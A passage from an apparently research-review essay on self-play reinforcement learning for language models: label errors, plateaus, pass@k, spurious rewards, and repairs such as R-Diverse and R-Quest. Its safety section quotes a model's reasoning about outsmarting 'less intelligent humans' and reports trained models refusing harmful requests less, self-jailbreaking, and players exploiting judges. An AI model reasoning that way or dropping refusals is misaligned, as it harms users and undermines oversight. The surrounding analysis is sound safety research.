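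Zhu and Kang's explanation of the damage resembles the coin example. The model earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong labels while its entropy dropped by 9%, because it could collect rewards by repeating mistakes it was already inclined to make. The resulting model still beat the base model on a single attempt, but with several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower. This loss matters more in a loop than in a single training run, because the next labels are chosen by a vote among ten attempts, and a correct answer that the model no longer produces can't be chosen.

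The kind of error also matters. If software flips each reward at random 40% of the time, a right answer still earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so training continues to favour right answers. But when a vote settles on the wrong label, every right answer to that problem earns 0. Zhu and Kang make this distinction when they dispute an earlier claim that models can learn well despite randomly flipped rewards. Evidence that training tolerates random errors is therefore of little relevance to R-Zero, whose errors are systematic.

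The same experiments suggest that wrong labels alone would not easily produce R-Zero's largest drop. Even with every label wrong, the model did not fall below its base on single attempts. It fell below only when Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random numbers, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points. R-Zero's score in round ten, more than 11 points below the base model's, looks more like the random-number result. Labels on problems with no answer may affect training much as random numbers do, although nobody has tested this directly in the self-play loop. Zhu and Kang also trained on fixed labels, whereas R-Zero's solver sets new ones every round, so its errors can compound.

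#### Loops that survive imperfect labels

Better labels have improved results in several other experiments. Liao and colleagues gave extra weight in the vote to answers that a Python program confirmed, which raised the average score on three benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 points for the five models they tested. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for true answers over model-generated ones on logic puzzles. But ordinary majority voting had already raised the averages in Liao and colleagues' experiments by 12 to 45 points, so a vote can be useful when people have written the problems, even though some of its labels are wrong.

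Replacing AERO's own labels with majority votes lowered its best overall score from 48.5 to 46.9, which removed more than half of its gain over the base model's 45.7. The accuracy of AERO's own labels fell from 72.3% in round one to 50.9% in round five, while its scores generally kept rising. R-Quest, which labels problems by majority vote as R-Zero does, reached its best mathematics score in round ten, when its votes were right on only 54.69% of valid problems.

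Models can therefore keep improving when about half of their training labels are right. This fits the 4B results, where scores rose or held steady until label accuracy fell below about half. However, the figures come from different judges and different selections of problems, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

#### Model collapse as the alternative

Huang and colleagues instead propose model collapse as the cause, a term that covers both a loss of diversity and the amplification of the model's own biases. Loss of diversity is a separate problem from label error, and it fits R-Zero's narrowing range of task types. But amplified bias describes well what happens when a wrong majority answer is rewarded, so that part of their explanation is the same as the label-error explanation. Their account does not predict that the 0.6B model would decline two rounds before the 4B model.

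The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. No single level of label accuracy triggers a decline in models of every size, and label error can't fully explain the plateau and decline. But wrong labels reduce the solver's gains, make its next votes less reliable and probably contribute to both the plateau and the later fall. A direct test would repeat R-Zero's later rounds with the same valid problems but use labels from a stronger model. The repair experiment by Li, Huang and colleagues changed the problems as well.

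## New ability or existing ability drawn out

A plateau could also occur without faults in the loop such as repeated problems, bad problems or wrong labels. The first rounds may only make the model more reliable at using abilities it already had, which would leave later rounds with little to improve. That would fit the plateaus that Wu, Li and Liu saw with human-written problems and correct answers.

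### How to tell the two apart

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a chance s of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail in a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

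On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, a base model always solves 30, solves another 30 on three attempts out of ten, and never solves the remaining 40. Its expected score with one attempt per problem is 39. Its pass@256 is 60, because it solves 60 problems at least once in 256 attempts. Training that only draws out existing ability can raise the one-attempt score to 60 but leaves pass@256 at 60. A model with new ability would solve some of the remaining 40.

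If a self-play loop only draws out existing ability, pass@1 should rise towards a fixed limit in smaller and smaller steps over later rounds, while pass@k for large k stays flat or falls. If the loop builds new ability, pass@k should rise too, and a plateau suggests that something in the loop has gone wrong. Neither view predicts that pass@1 will fall below the base model's.

The boundary between new and existing ability is partly a convention. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that with an astronomically large number of sampled answers per problem (k), even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. They therefore use practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024.

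### Training with correct answers

Yue and colleagues applied the test to models trained with GRPO on human-written problems and correct answers, without self-play. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem (small k), but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark. On Minerva, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

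Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses had inflated the base models' scores by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that the models rarely solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23.

Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model across the whole pass@k curve, so size alone does not determine which problems a model can solve.

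Training also stopped well short of the supposed limit, the base model's pass@256. With six reinforcement-learning algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points lower. If training does exhaust the model's existing ability, it must exhaust only the part that this kind of training can reach.

Rare correct answers are hard to reinforce because they seldom appear in training. If R-Zero's solver has a 1% chance of solving a problem, only about 5% of its groups of five answers contain a correct one. That answer almost always loses the majority vote that decides which answer to reward, so training penalizes it. Apart from skills that carry over from other problems, R-Zero can draw out only answers that are already the most common.

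In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main result on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the limit of its ability, and picked 20 problems near it. The model trained on a teacher's solutions to these problems before resuming GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models.

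The teacher's solutions are outside information, so this finding fits the distillation result. However, Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could do without such help. The limit may depend partly on how long and how well researchers train the model.

### Knights and Knaves

Qi and colleagues tested how far a model can improve on a fixed set of problems when it judges its own work. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight and his statement would be false, which is impossible. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

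The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 models. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. Solutions it mostly accepted became good examples, and those it mostly rejected became bad ones. Direct preference optimization then trained the model to prefer the good examples. Most training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests used two to eight.

Qi and colleagues compared four strategies:

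- single-round verification, which runs this procedure once;
- revision, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its solution over several turns, and training uses cases where it judged the old version wrong and the new one right;
- iterative training, which repeats the single-round procedure on the same puzzles;
- a curriculum, which trains on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

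| Training of the 4B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Single-round verification | 40.7 |
| Revision | 42.2 |
| Iterative training, three rounds | 44.1 |
| Curriculum | 44.8 |
| One round with true answers | 46.6 |
| Curriculum with true answers | 53.3 |

The three rounds of iterative training added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The last gain is within the noise, and it appeared with only one of the four thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried for accepting a solution in round three. The other three gave lower scores than the best result of round two.

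Exhausted ability alone does not explain this plateau, because the model could still learn a good deal from the same easy puzzles. When Qi and colleagues used true answers for the third round instead of the model's own judgements, accuracy rose from 43.3 to 52.6. Training on its own judgements no longer helped the model much, although those judgements had improved. On a sample of 100 solutions, half of them right, the 4B model judged 55% correctly before training and 72% after one round.

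The pass@k results seem to suggest that training drew out existing ability. Over three rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0 to 44.1, while pass@32 only rose from 78.0 to 78.8. But pass@32 is a weak test on these puzzles. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers, so 32 random guesses would almost always solve a puzzle with two or three people, and would solve about 60% of puzzles averaged over the seven sizes. MATH-500 provides better evidence because guessing is much harder there. Three rounds of training on a general set of reasoning problems raised pass@1 from 75.8 to 78.3 and pass@32 from 93.8 to 94.0, though the base model had only about six points left to gain on pass@32.

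Gemma 12B came closest to matching the gains from training on true answers. It scored 47.5 before training, 52.8 after revision and 53.6 after one round with true answers, so it gained 5.3 points from its own feedback, compared with 6.1 from true answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at judging and correcting their own work. The 1B model gained nothing from revision, because it broke almost as many correct solutions as it fixed wrong ones.

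The 12B result is less impressive than it sounds because it is compared with a single round of training on true answers. For the 4B model, a curriculum with true answers scored 6.7 points higher than one round, and Qi and colleagues report no such result for the 12B model. Gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. When the 4B model trained on the general reasoning problems, a single round added 1.6 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K.

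These experiments had no proposer, so they show that a plateau can occur without repetitive or invalid generated problems. They did not test how much a proposer could help by writing problems near the edge of the solver's ability.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Training that draws out existing ability may not need accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

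| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the majority of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| it matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| a random draw with even odds says so | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the solutions without code. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its solutions. Across the reward rules, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for an average of 58.3% of the gain.

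A large part of this required no training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%, a gain of 15 points. The same opening lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points, because that model was worse with code than with words.

With random rewards, GRPO is as likely to raise the probability of any answer as to lower it, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits each update. Clipping keeps the updates from fully cancelling, which leaves a net push towards behaviour the model already favours. When they removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse by chance.

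The effect depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes harmed them. Even for Qwen, correct rewards clearly worked better on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study. The other reward rules changed the score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven such papers, including this one, and found that most of them understated the untrained models' scores. Some trained models scored lower than their base models do under a standard evaluation. They conclude that much of the improvement could come from fixing prompts, answer formats and sampling settings.

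Other papers explain the gains by memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to data contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards switch the model from reasoning to memorized shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems it considers new to Qwen2.5-Math, and argues that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the model's entropy.

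Zhu and Kang's results on the same Qwen model also weaken the claim. The wrong labels used by Shao and colleagues beat the format reward by about ten points, but this advantage disappeared when the wrong labels were cleaned. All these accounts attribute the gain to something already in the model, but a remembered answer or a tidier format is hardly a reasoning ability.

### Learnable information

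*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a self-play loop can build a new ability. The problems, answers and judgements in a closed loop all come from the same weights, so the loop cannot create information in the ordinary sense. It can still make hidden information usable, because some operations are much easier in one direction than the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A model could therefore write factoring problems that it knows the answers to but could not yet solve. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks, in which the solver works back from a program's output to an input, use the same asymmetry.

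Their definition treats learning as compression. A learner with limited parameters and limited computing time looks for the model P of the data X that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the description of P, and the second is the average length of the data when encoded using P. At the minimum, the first term measures learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second measures what still looks random to this learner. A thousand copies of one easy problem score low on both terms, while a list of random digits scores low on the first and high on the second. The same problems can be learnable for a large model but look random to a small one.

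Liu and colleagues argue that a loop keeps improving only if learnable information grows from round to round, which requires three conditions. The proposer and the judge have to improve along with the solver. The model's size or thinking time has to grow so that it can absorb more complex material. The loop has to seek new outside information suited to the solver's current level. Under this theory, a plateau can come from a model that is too small or a loop that is closed, even if every label is correct.

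The evidence for the theory is thin. Liu and colleagues estimated learnable information by training a model on the generated problems and measuring how much its predictions of the same text improved. In one experiment, stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information. The amount rose and then fell as the solver got larger, which they attribute to large models memorizing the data.

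In the other experiment, a 3B model trained with Absolute Zero for nine iterations. The solver's reward on abduction tasks rose from 0.147 to 0.941, close to the maximum of 1, while the proposer's reward fell from −0.152 to −0.458. The solver had nearly mastered the abduction tasks the proposer gave it, as one would expect if useful practice were running out. Learnable information showed no steady trend in any of the three task types.

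The swings in learnable information may come from how it was estimated. For induction tasks, the estimate was about 76,000 bits in five iterations and between 459,000 and 474,000 in the other four. The estimate depends on which pass through the data gives the best compression, so a switch from one pass to another could make it jump. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have validated the measure and that learnable information need not be useful for any task. They also give no benchmark scores for these iterations, so the experiment does not link learnable information to a plateau.

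### How much of the early gain this explains

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and a reward for format alone produced nearly half. These shares can't be applied directly to R-Zero, which trained newer Qwen3 models for far fewer steps, but format could still matter there. If the higher of the two published scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base is more accurate, about half of R-Zero's reported gain came from how the evaluation treated the base model.

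Much of the rest is probably existing ability too. Shao and colleagues trained a model on the majority answers it gave before training, and got 93% of the gain that correct rewards produced. R-Zero's solver does something close to this in round one. Models related to Llama also gained less than most Qwen models in both R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which fits the idea that Qwen models have more existing ability to draw out.

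Exhaustion of the base model's existing ability explains the timing of R-Zero's plateau less well. R-Zero's scores began to fall after round three, but R-Quest, which also started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same kind of labels, reached its best scores in round ten. The base model could therefore still improve after round three. It is unknown whether R-Quest built new ability or drew out more of what the model already had.

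Exhaustion may still help explain the later falls. Once the easy gains have gone, correct labels add little, while wrong labels and badly posed problems keep pushing the model in the wrong direction. The same error rate could then do little visible damage in round one but lower the score in round four. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test part of it with little effort if Huang and colleagues kept the 32 answers their models gave to each AIME problem. Comparing pass@32 across rounds would show whether the early gains included any problems the base model could not already solve.

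## Unsafe reasoning in models trained by self-play

A held-out score measures only the abilities that its benchmarks test. In several self-play experiments, models got better at mathematics and code while becoming more willing to comply with harmful requests. Stopping training at the highest-scoring round would not have prevented this, because the models began refusing less before their scores peaked.

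### The "uh-oh moment"

The Absolute Zero paper contains more striking but much weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5 models but also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They report that this model "occasionally" produced worrying reasoning during training and mention "several instances" elsewhere, but they print only one.

In the printed example, the model plans a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output will be very hard to predict. The function is meant to puzzle other machine-learning models, including one the model calls "Snippi". The model then writes that the aim is "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and that this is "for the brains behind the future". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and describe the reasoning as unexpected and potentially unsafe. According to the caption,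 it appeared at step 132, about a quarter of the way through the 500-step run.

One example can't establish how often the model wrote such passages. Each training step uses 384 proposals and solutions, so the model had produced about 50,000 by step 132 and would produce 192,000 in a full run. If one in 10,000 contained a passage like this, a full run would include about 19. "Several instances" could mean a lower or higher rate. The example also can't show a trend, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how many such passages appeared early and late in training, or whether the untrained Llama model would also write them given the same prompt. They say they are releasing their training logs, so other researchers may be able to count the passages.

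The passage is also poor evidence of intent. It reads like the work of the proposer, which is told to write a program that takes deep reasoning to predict. The instructions describe the result as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", which may have prompted the comparison of machines and humans. The proposer also gets a higher reward when the solver usually fails, so trying to outsmart a machine is a fair description of its task. The remark about "less intelligent humans" still goes beyond anything in the instructions. Zhao and colleagues don't report that the model did anything except plan a puzzle.

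The passage could also be noise from a weak model. Before self-play, Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 3.4% on the paper's six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. After training, it averaged 6.8%. In another printed sample, the trained Llama model works through a program that checks whether a word begins with "code". Given the input "cookie", it writes that a variable contains "codecandide", a word that appears nowhere in the program. It then says the test succeeds "for a minute", but still gives the right answer, False. A model that reasons like this could easily write a grandiose sentence by accident. Weak reasoning would explain the passage, but not the measured changes in how other models respond to harmful requests.

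*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* quotes the sentence about outsmarting humans and warns that self-play may amplify such patterns, because nothing outside the loop corrects the model's intermediate reasoning. The warning is plausible, but this position paper does not measure safety over successive rounds. Its experiments on the loops concern variety and plateaus. In one, several models wrote 1,000 requests each, with or without starting examples. Without examples, the requests from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 had Vendi scores of 12.0 and 11.1, meaning roughly a dozen distinct kinds of request. The best way of using a human-written pool of 175 examples raised the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0. In the other, two Qwen2.5-Math models trained repeatedly on their own labels. Over three iterations, the smaller model's average mathematics score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger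 one's from 45.3 to 50.6, after which further training brought little gain or a loss.

### Refusals before and after self-play

In a separate study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of the released Absolute Zero models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after self-play. They sent each model harmful requests from HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and a third collection, and used judge models to decide whether the responses were safe. After self-play, every model was less safe on HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. The versions specialized for programming also refused fewer requests for risky code.

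Shao and colleagues reran Absolute Zero on two 7B models for 200 steps and tested the models on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe responses trended downward throughout. They conclude that each step of self-improvement contributes to the decline, but the smoothed curves are better evidence of a gradual decline than of a loss at every step.

Safety also declined in two other kinds of self-training. AgentGen, which trains a model on planning tasks in model-generated environments, made a 70B Llama model less safe on a safety test for agents. SEAgent, a system that operates a computer, trains on its own recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

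Shao and colleagues also report a much larger drop, from 99.4% to 54.4%, in how often a coding agent refused harmful requests. The agent's weights never changed in this experiment, but it received a summary of strategies from its earlier coding tasks along with each new request. Safety can therefore decline without training, but this drop doesn't measure the effect of self-play training.

The most detailed measurements of self-play come from Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They started with three small models that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained each one for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a method based on GRPO that they describe as using mathematics problems the model generates itself. They measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. These are the results for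 EVOL-RL:

| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training | Not refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% | 0.96% → 30.15% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% | 1.35% → 24.62% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% | 3.78% → 27.87% |

The number of harmful requests the Qwen model failed to refuse rose about thirtyfold. Results under Absolute Zero were similar. Under both methods, refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and then levelled off at around 70% to 75%. The steady decline that Shao and colleagues saw over 200 steps could be the early part of the same curve. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to reduce refusals further, but their data give little support for that because refusal rates levelled off.

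A refusal rate doesn't measure how dangerous a model's answers are, since a model with one billion parameters may answer a harmful request with something useless. Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which gives them some reason to emphasize the problem. Even so, two research groups using different starting models and tests both found that refusal rates declined, so the effect is probably real. Neither group tested R-Zero or Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the "uh-oh moment", so it is unclear what happens to refusals once a loop's held-out score starts to fall.

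### Why training on harmless problems could weaken refusals

The simplest explanation is that the reward depends only on getting the answer right. It doesn't reward the model for keeping its earlier safety training, and Absolute Zero has no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Refusals more likely weaken as a side effect, when updates that improve problem-solving also change weights the model uses to recognize and decline harmful requests, than because the reward counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model rarely has a reason to refuse a harmless Python puzzle, so that penalty probably matters little.

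Liu and colleagues tested this idea by trying to keep the relevant part of the model from changing. They used transcoders, which are networks that break down the activity inside a model's layers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of refusing a harmful request, and kept only the features that mattered across three sets of harmful prompts. These made up 1.2% to 1.8% of the total.

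They then changed the activity of these features while the models answered new harmful requests. Switching the features off reduced the Llama model's refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect and moved the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues repeated the self-play runs with a penalty that grew as the activity of the chosen features moved away from its original pattern. All three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests, and their reasoning scores rose about as much as in the runs without the penalty. If this result holds up, these loops can improve a model's reasoning without making it lose its refusals.

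A strong penalty, however, also makes a model refuse harmless requests. At the strength Liu and colleagues say they used, the models refused up to 18% of a set of ordinary requests. They also give two different values for that strength, 0.1 and 0.8, and report that a Llama model trained at 0.5 refused only about 90% of harmful requests, so it is hard to tell which setting produced the main results.

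Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical bound. If the penalized change stays below ε, the average probability of a refusal can change by at most C√ε, where C is a constant that depends on the model and the chosen features. The bound's usefulness depends on which features are chosen. The Llama model still refused almost half of the harmful requests with the chosen features switched off, so other parts of the model must also contribute to refusals.

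Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and easily worn away, but this is a less convincing explanation for some of their results. One of their starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, had been pretrained but had not gone through the later stage in which developers normally teach a model to refuse. Some of its safe responses may have been poor attempts to do what the user asked. If self-play made the model better at following requests, including harmful ones, the share of safe responses would fall even though the model had little safety training to lose. This conjecture doesn't apply to the models that Liu and colleagues used, which refused almost everything at the start.

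#### Evidence from training without self-play

Self-play may not be the cause, since other kinds of harmless training can have the same effect. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a model's harmful score (lower is better) rose from 16.70 to 60.40 after the model was trained on reasoning. That change is larger than any drop in refusals that Liu and colleagues report, although the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison.

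*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes one way this can happen. After harmless reasoning training, some models reasoned their way out of following their safety rules, even though the user's prompt contained no trick. The paper attributes this partly to a general increase in compliance and partly to the reasoning itself, which can lead a model to treat a harmful request as less harmful than it is. This is stronger evidence of unsafe reasoning than the "uh-oh moment", because it links what a model writes while reasoning to whether it helps with a harmful request.

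Training on reasoning can make a model less compliant. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models that had learned to reason in different ways with matched models that had not. On a set of short ethical questions, supervised training on written-out reasoning raised refusals of harmless questions from 0.52% to 82.73% and lowered accuracy from 59.14% to 25.72%. Even harmless training can therefore make a model refuse too often or too rarely.

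*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) is the main evidence against the fading explanation. It reports that reinforcement learning with verified answers improved reasoning without making models less safe, and it offers a theoretical argument for why. Absolute Zero also uses verified answers, so this finding conflicts with the declines that Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured. The difference may be due to the starting model, the number of training steps, whether the model also learns to write problems, or other details of training. To separate the effect of self-play from that of reinforcement learning in general, an experiment could train two copies of an instruction-following model for the same number of steps, one on fixed problems and the other on problems it writes itself, and measure refusals throughout.

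Self-play makes unsafe reasoning harder to manage. In ordinary training, developers choose the data and can add examples of requests that the model should refuse. Shao and colleagues point out that a self-play loop generates its own data, which gives developers less of this control. They also found that safety declined even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out harmful problems would probably not be enough.

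Developers can also add safety training after the loop has finished, but the results vary and seem to depend a good deal on the kind of training. When Shao and colleagues tried this on an Absolute Zero model, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small amount of training in safety reasoning largely solved the problem and preserved the models' reasoning ability. In *Safety Tax*, safety training restored safety but reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7.09% with one dataset and by 30.91% with another that taught the model to refuse directly.

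### Making safety the object of the game

Researchers can train safety through self-play instead of repairing it afterwards. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduces one such method, Self-RedTeam. Broadly, one model plays both an attacker, which writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which tries to respond safely. As each role improves, it gives the other harder practice.

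The paper compares four instruction-following models with versions trained by Self-RedTeam. For each model, the trained version appears to do better on seven to nine of eleven safety-related scores. Self-play can therefore make a model safer when the reward depends on safe behaviour.

The gains can come at the expense of other abilities. In the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 20.99 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, when it reasoned before answering and trained only by self-play. Adding supervised training raised the score to 38.09, with broadly similar safety scores. Language Self-Play had a similar problem when its solver picked up the habit of answering in Python. In both cases, training improved what the narrow reward measured but did not protect other useful behaviour.

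Safety is also harder to score than a Python puzzle because no program can reliably decide whether a response is harmful. A safety game therefore usually needs another model as a judge, and the players can learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* measured how easily superficial features mislead judges, using 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distract from the quality of an answer. Nine models chose the better of two answers only 36% to 54% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing. With written criteria for what to reward, their averages rose to between 64% and 84%. The test did not cover harmful requests, but a judge that prefers long or confident answers could also misjudge a safety game.

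Self-RedTeam trains for safety, whereas Absolute Zero and R-Zero train for reasoning. Liu and colleagues tried to combine the two aims by adding a reward model that penalizes unsafe outputs to their self-play runs. Refusals fell less than without the reward model, but reasoning also improved less.

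## Changes that made the loops last longer

If repeated and invalid problems make a loop plateau or collapse, keeping them out should make it last longer. Since late 2025, several groups have modified R-Zero or Absolute Zero in ways that test this. Their best results beat the unmodified loops by a few points, and one system has kept its gains for ten rounds. Most of these systems also use information from outside the model, which makes it harder to tell what a closed loop could do.

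### A memory of old problems

R-Zero penalizes a problem only when its wording resembles that of others in the same batch. R-Diverse, which Li, He and colleagues introduced in February 2026, compares problems by how one would solve them and includes problems from earlier rounds in the comparison.

A separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, first turns each problem into a short Python function meant to solve it. The prompt requires the model to move the problem's numbers out of the function body and forbids meaningful variable names. A problem about a farm with 35 chickens and rabbits and 94 legs should therefore produce the same function as one about a car park with 35 motorcycles and cars and 94 wheels. Another model then converts each function into an embedding, and the similarity between two embeddings, which is at most 1, measures how alike the problems are. The function is never run,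 so it doesn't have to be correct.

A memory bank holds the embedding of every earlier problem that passed the difficulty filter. For each new problem, the software finds the highest similarity to any stored problem and the average similarity to all of them. It then subtracts this penalty from the proposer's reward:

½ × max(0, highest − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average − 0.25)

If the highest similarity is 0.9 and the average is 0.45, the penalty is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3. In R-Diverse, a problem that splits the solver's answers evenly earns 0.5, so this penalty would reduce its reward to 0.2. Using the highest similarity penalizes near-copies, while using the average discourages the proposer from returning to areas that already have many problems. R-Diverse also uses the code embeddings in R-Zero's within-batch penalty. To keep the solver from forgetting older skills, it takes 30% of the solver's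 training problems from memory.

The average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks rose in every round for both model sizes. The middle row of the table leaves out AIME 2025, on which the 4B model's score varied between 2.19 and 16.04 from round to round.

| Model | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |
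| 4B without AIME 2025 | 48.65 | 55.20 | 58.05 | 58.08 | 57.56 | 59.51 |
| 8B | 49.18 | 54.18 | 54.70 | 55.40 | 55.95 | 56.46 |

The 4B model's steady climb thus depends partly on one small benchmark, AIME 2025. On the other six, its score was flat from round two to round four and then rose by two points. The 8B model's average keeps rising with or without AIME 2025. In either case, neither model shows the fall that the same authors saw in R-Zero, where the 4B model ended round five at 42.9.

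When Li, He and colleagues removed the memory, the 4B score dropped from 52.59 to 49.62. Removing the comparison of solution code instead gave 50.50, and removing only the replay of old problems gave 51.18. If these are round-five scores, as 52.59 is, each partial version still finished at least six points above R-Zero. In that case, either kind of protection against repetition would have been enough to prevent a collapse within five rounds. The paper gives no round-by-round scores for the partial versions, so their scores may have been falling by the end.

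An independent test found a much smaller benefit from R-Diverse. Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description and compared it with R-Zero under the same evaluation. The best 4B score over five rounds was 49.82 for R-Diverse and 49.10 for R-Zero, up from a base score of 46.17. That lead of 0.72 points is within the noise, whereas Li, He and colleagues report a lead of 3.52. However, Li, Huang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and their rebuilt version may have missed details that matter.

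R-Diverse does nothing about badly posed problems. The coding model's prompt instructs it to guess the intended problem and write code for that, without pointing out the flaw. This step might have caught many bad problems, but it repairs them without flagging them, and only for comparison.

### A solver that can reject a problem

Li, Huang and colleagues designed R-Quest, published in October 2026, to check that each problem is new and makes sense. After some training, the solver itself checks whether a problem makes sense.

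That training used 1,943 of the R-Zero problems, which GPT-5.6 Sol had labeled valid or invalid, along with its answers to the 802 valid ones. People reviewed the cases that further automated checks could not settle. The base model trained on these problems for 15 GRPO steps. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or for answering INVALID to an invalid problem, and −0.5 for calling a valid problem invalid. The penalty discouraged the model from rejecting everything, which would have earned the full reward on the 59% of problems that were invalid. This preparation raised the 4B model's mathematics score only from 46.17 to 47.07, so most of the later gain came from the loop.

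Once the loop is running, the solver answers each new problem nine times and may answer INVALID. If at least five of the nine answers are INVALID, the proposer's reward is one half minus the share of INVALID answers, which is always negative (−0.28 for seven, for example). If the problem passes, the solver writes ten ordinary solutions, and the proposer's reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the level of agreement among their answers. The solver trains only on problems that pass both the validity check and R-Zero's usual difficulty filter.

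The proposer also has to pass a novelty check to earn anything for difficulty. Each batch starts with 2,048 proposed problems. For each one, the software picks eight others at random, and a frozen copy of the base model judges whether any of them is a variation of the same exercise. One match cancels the reward. If a share p of the other problems has the same task type, the chance of passing is about

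(1 − p)⁸

That is 43% when 10% of the others share the type and 6% when 30% do. A problem of the more common type would therefore earn at most 0.03 on average, compared with 0.5 for a new type. R-Zero's penalty, by contrast, barely affects problems of a common type if their wording varies.

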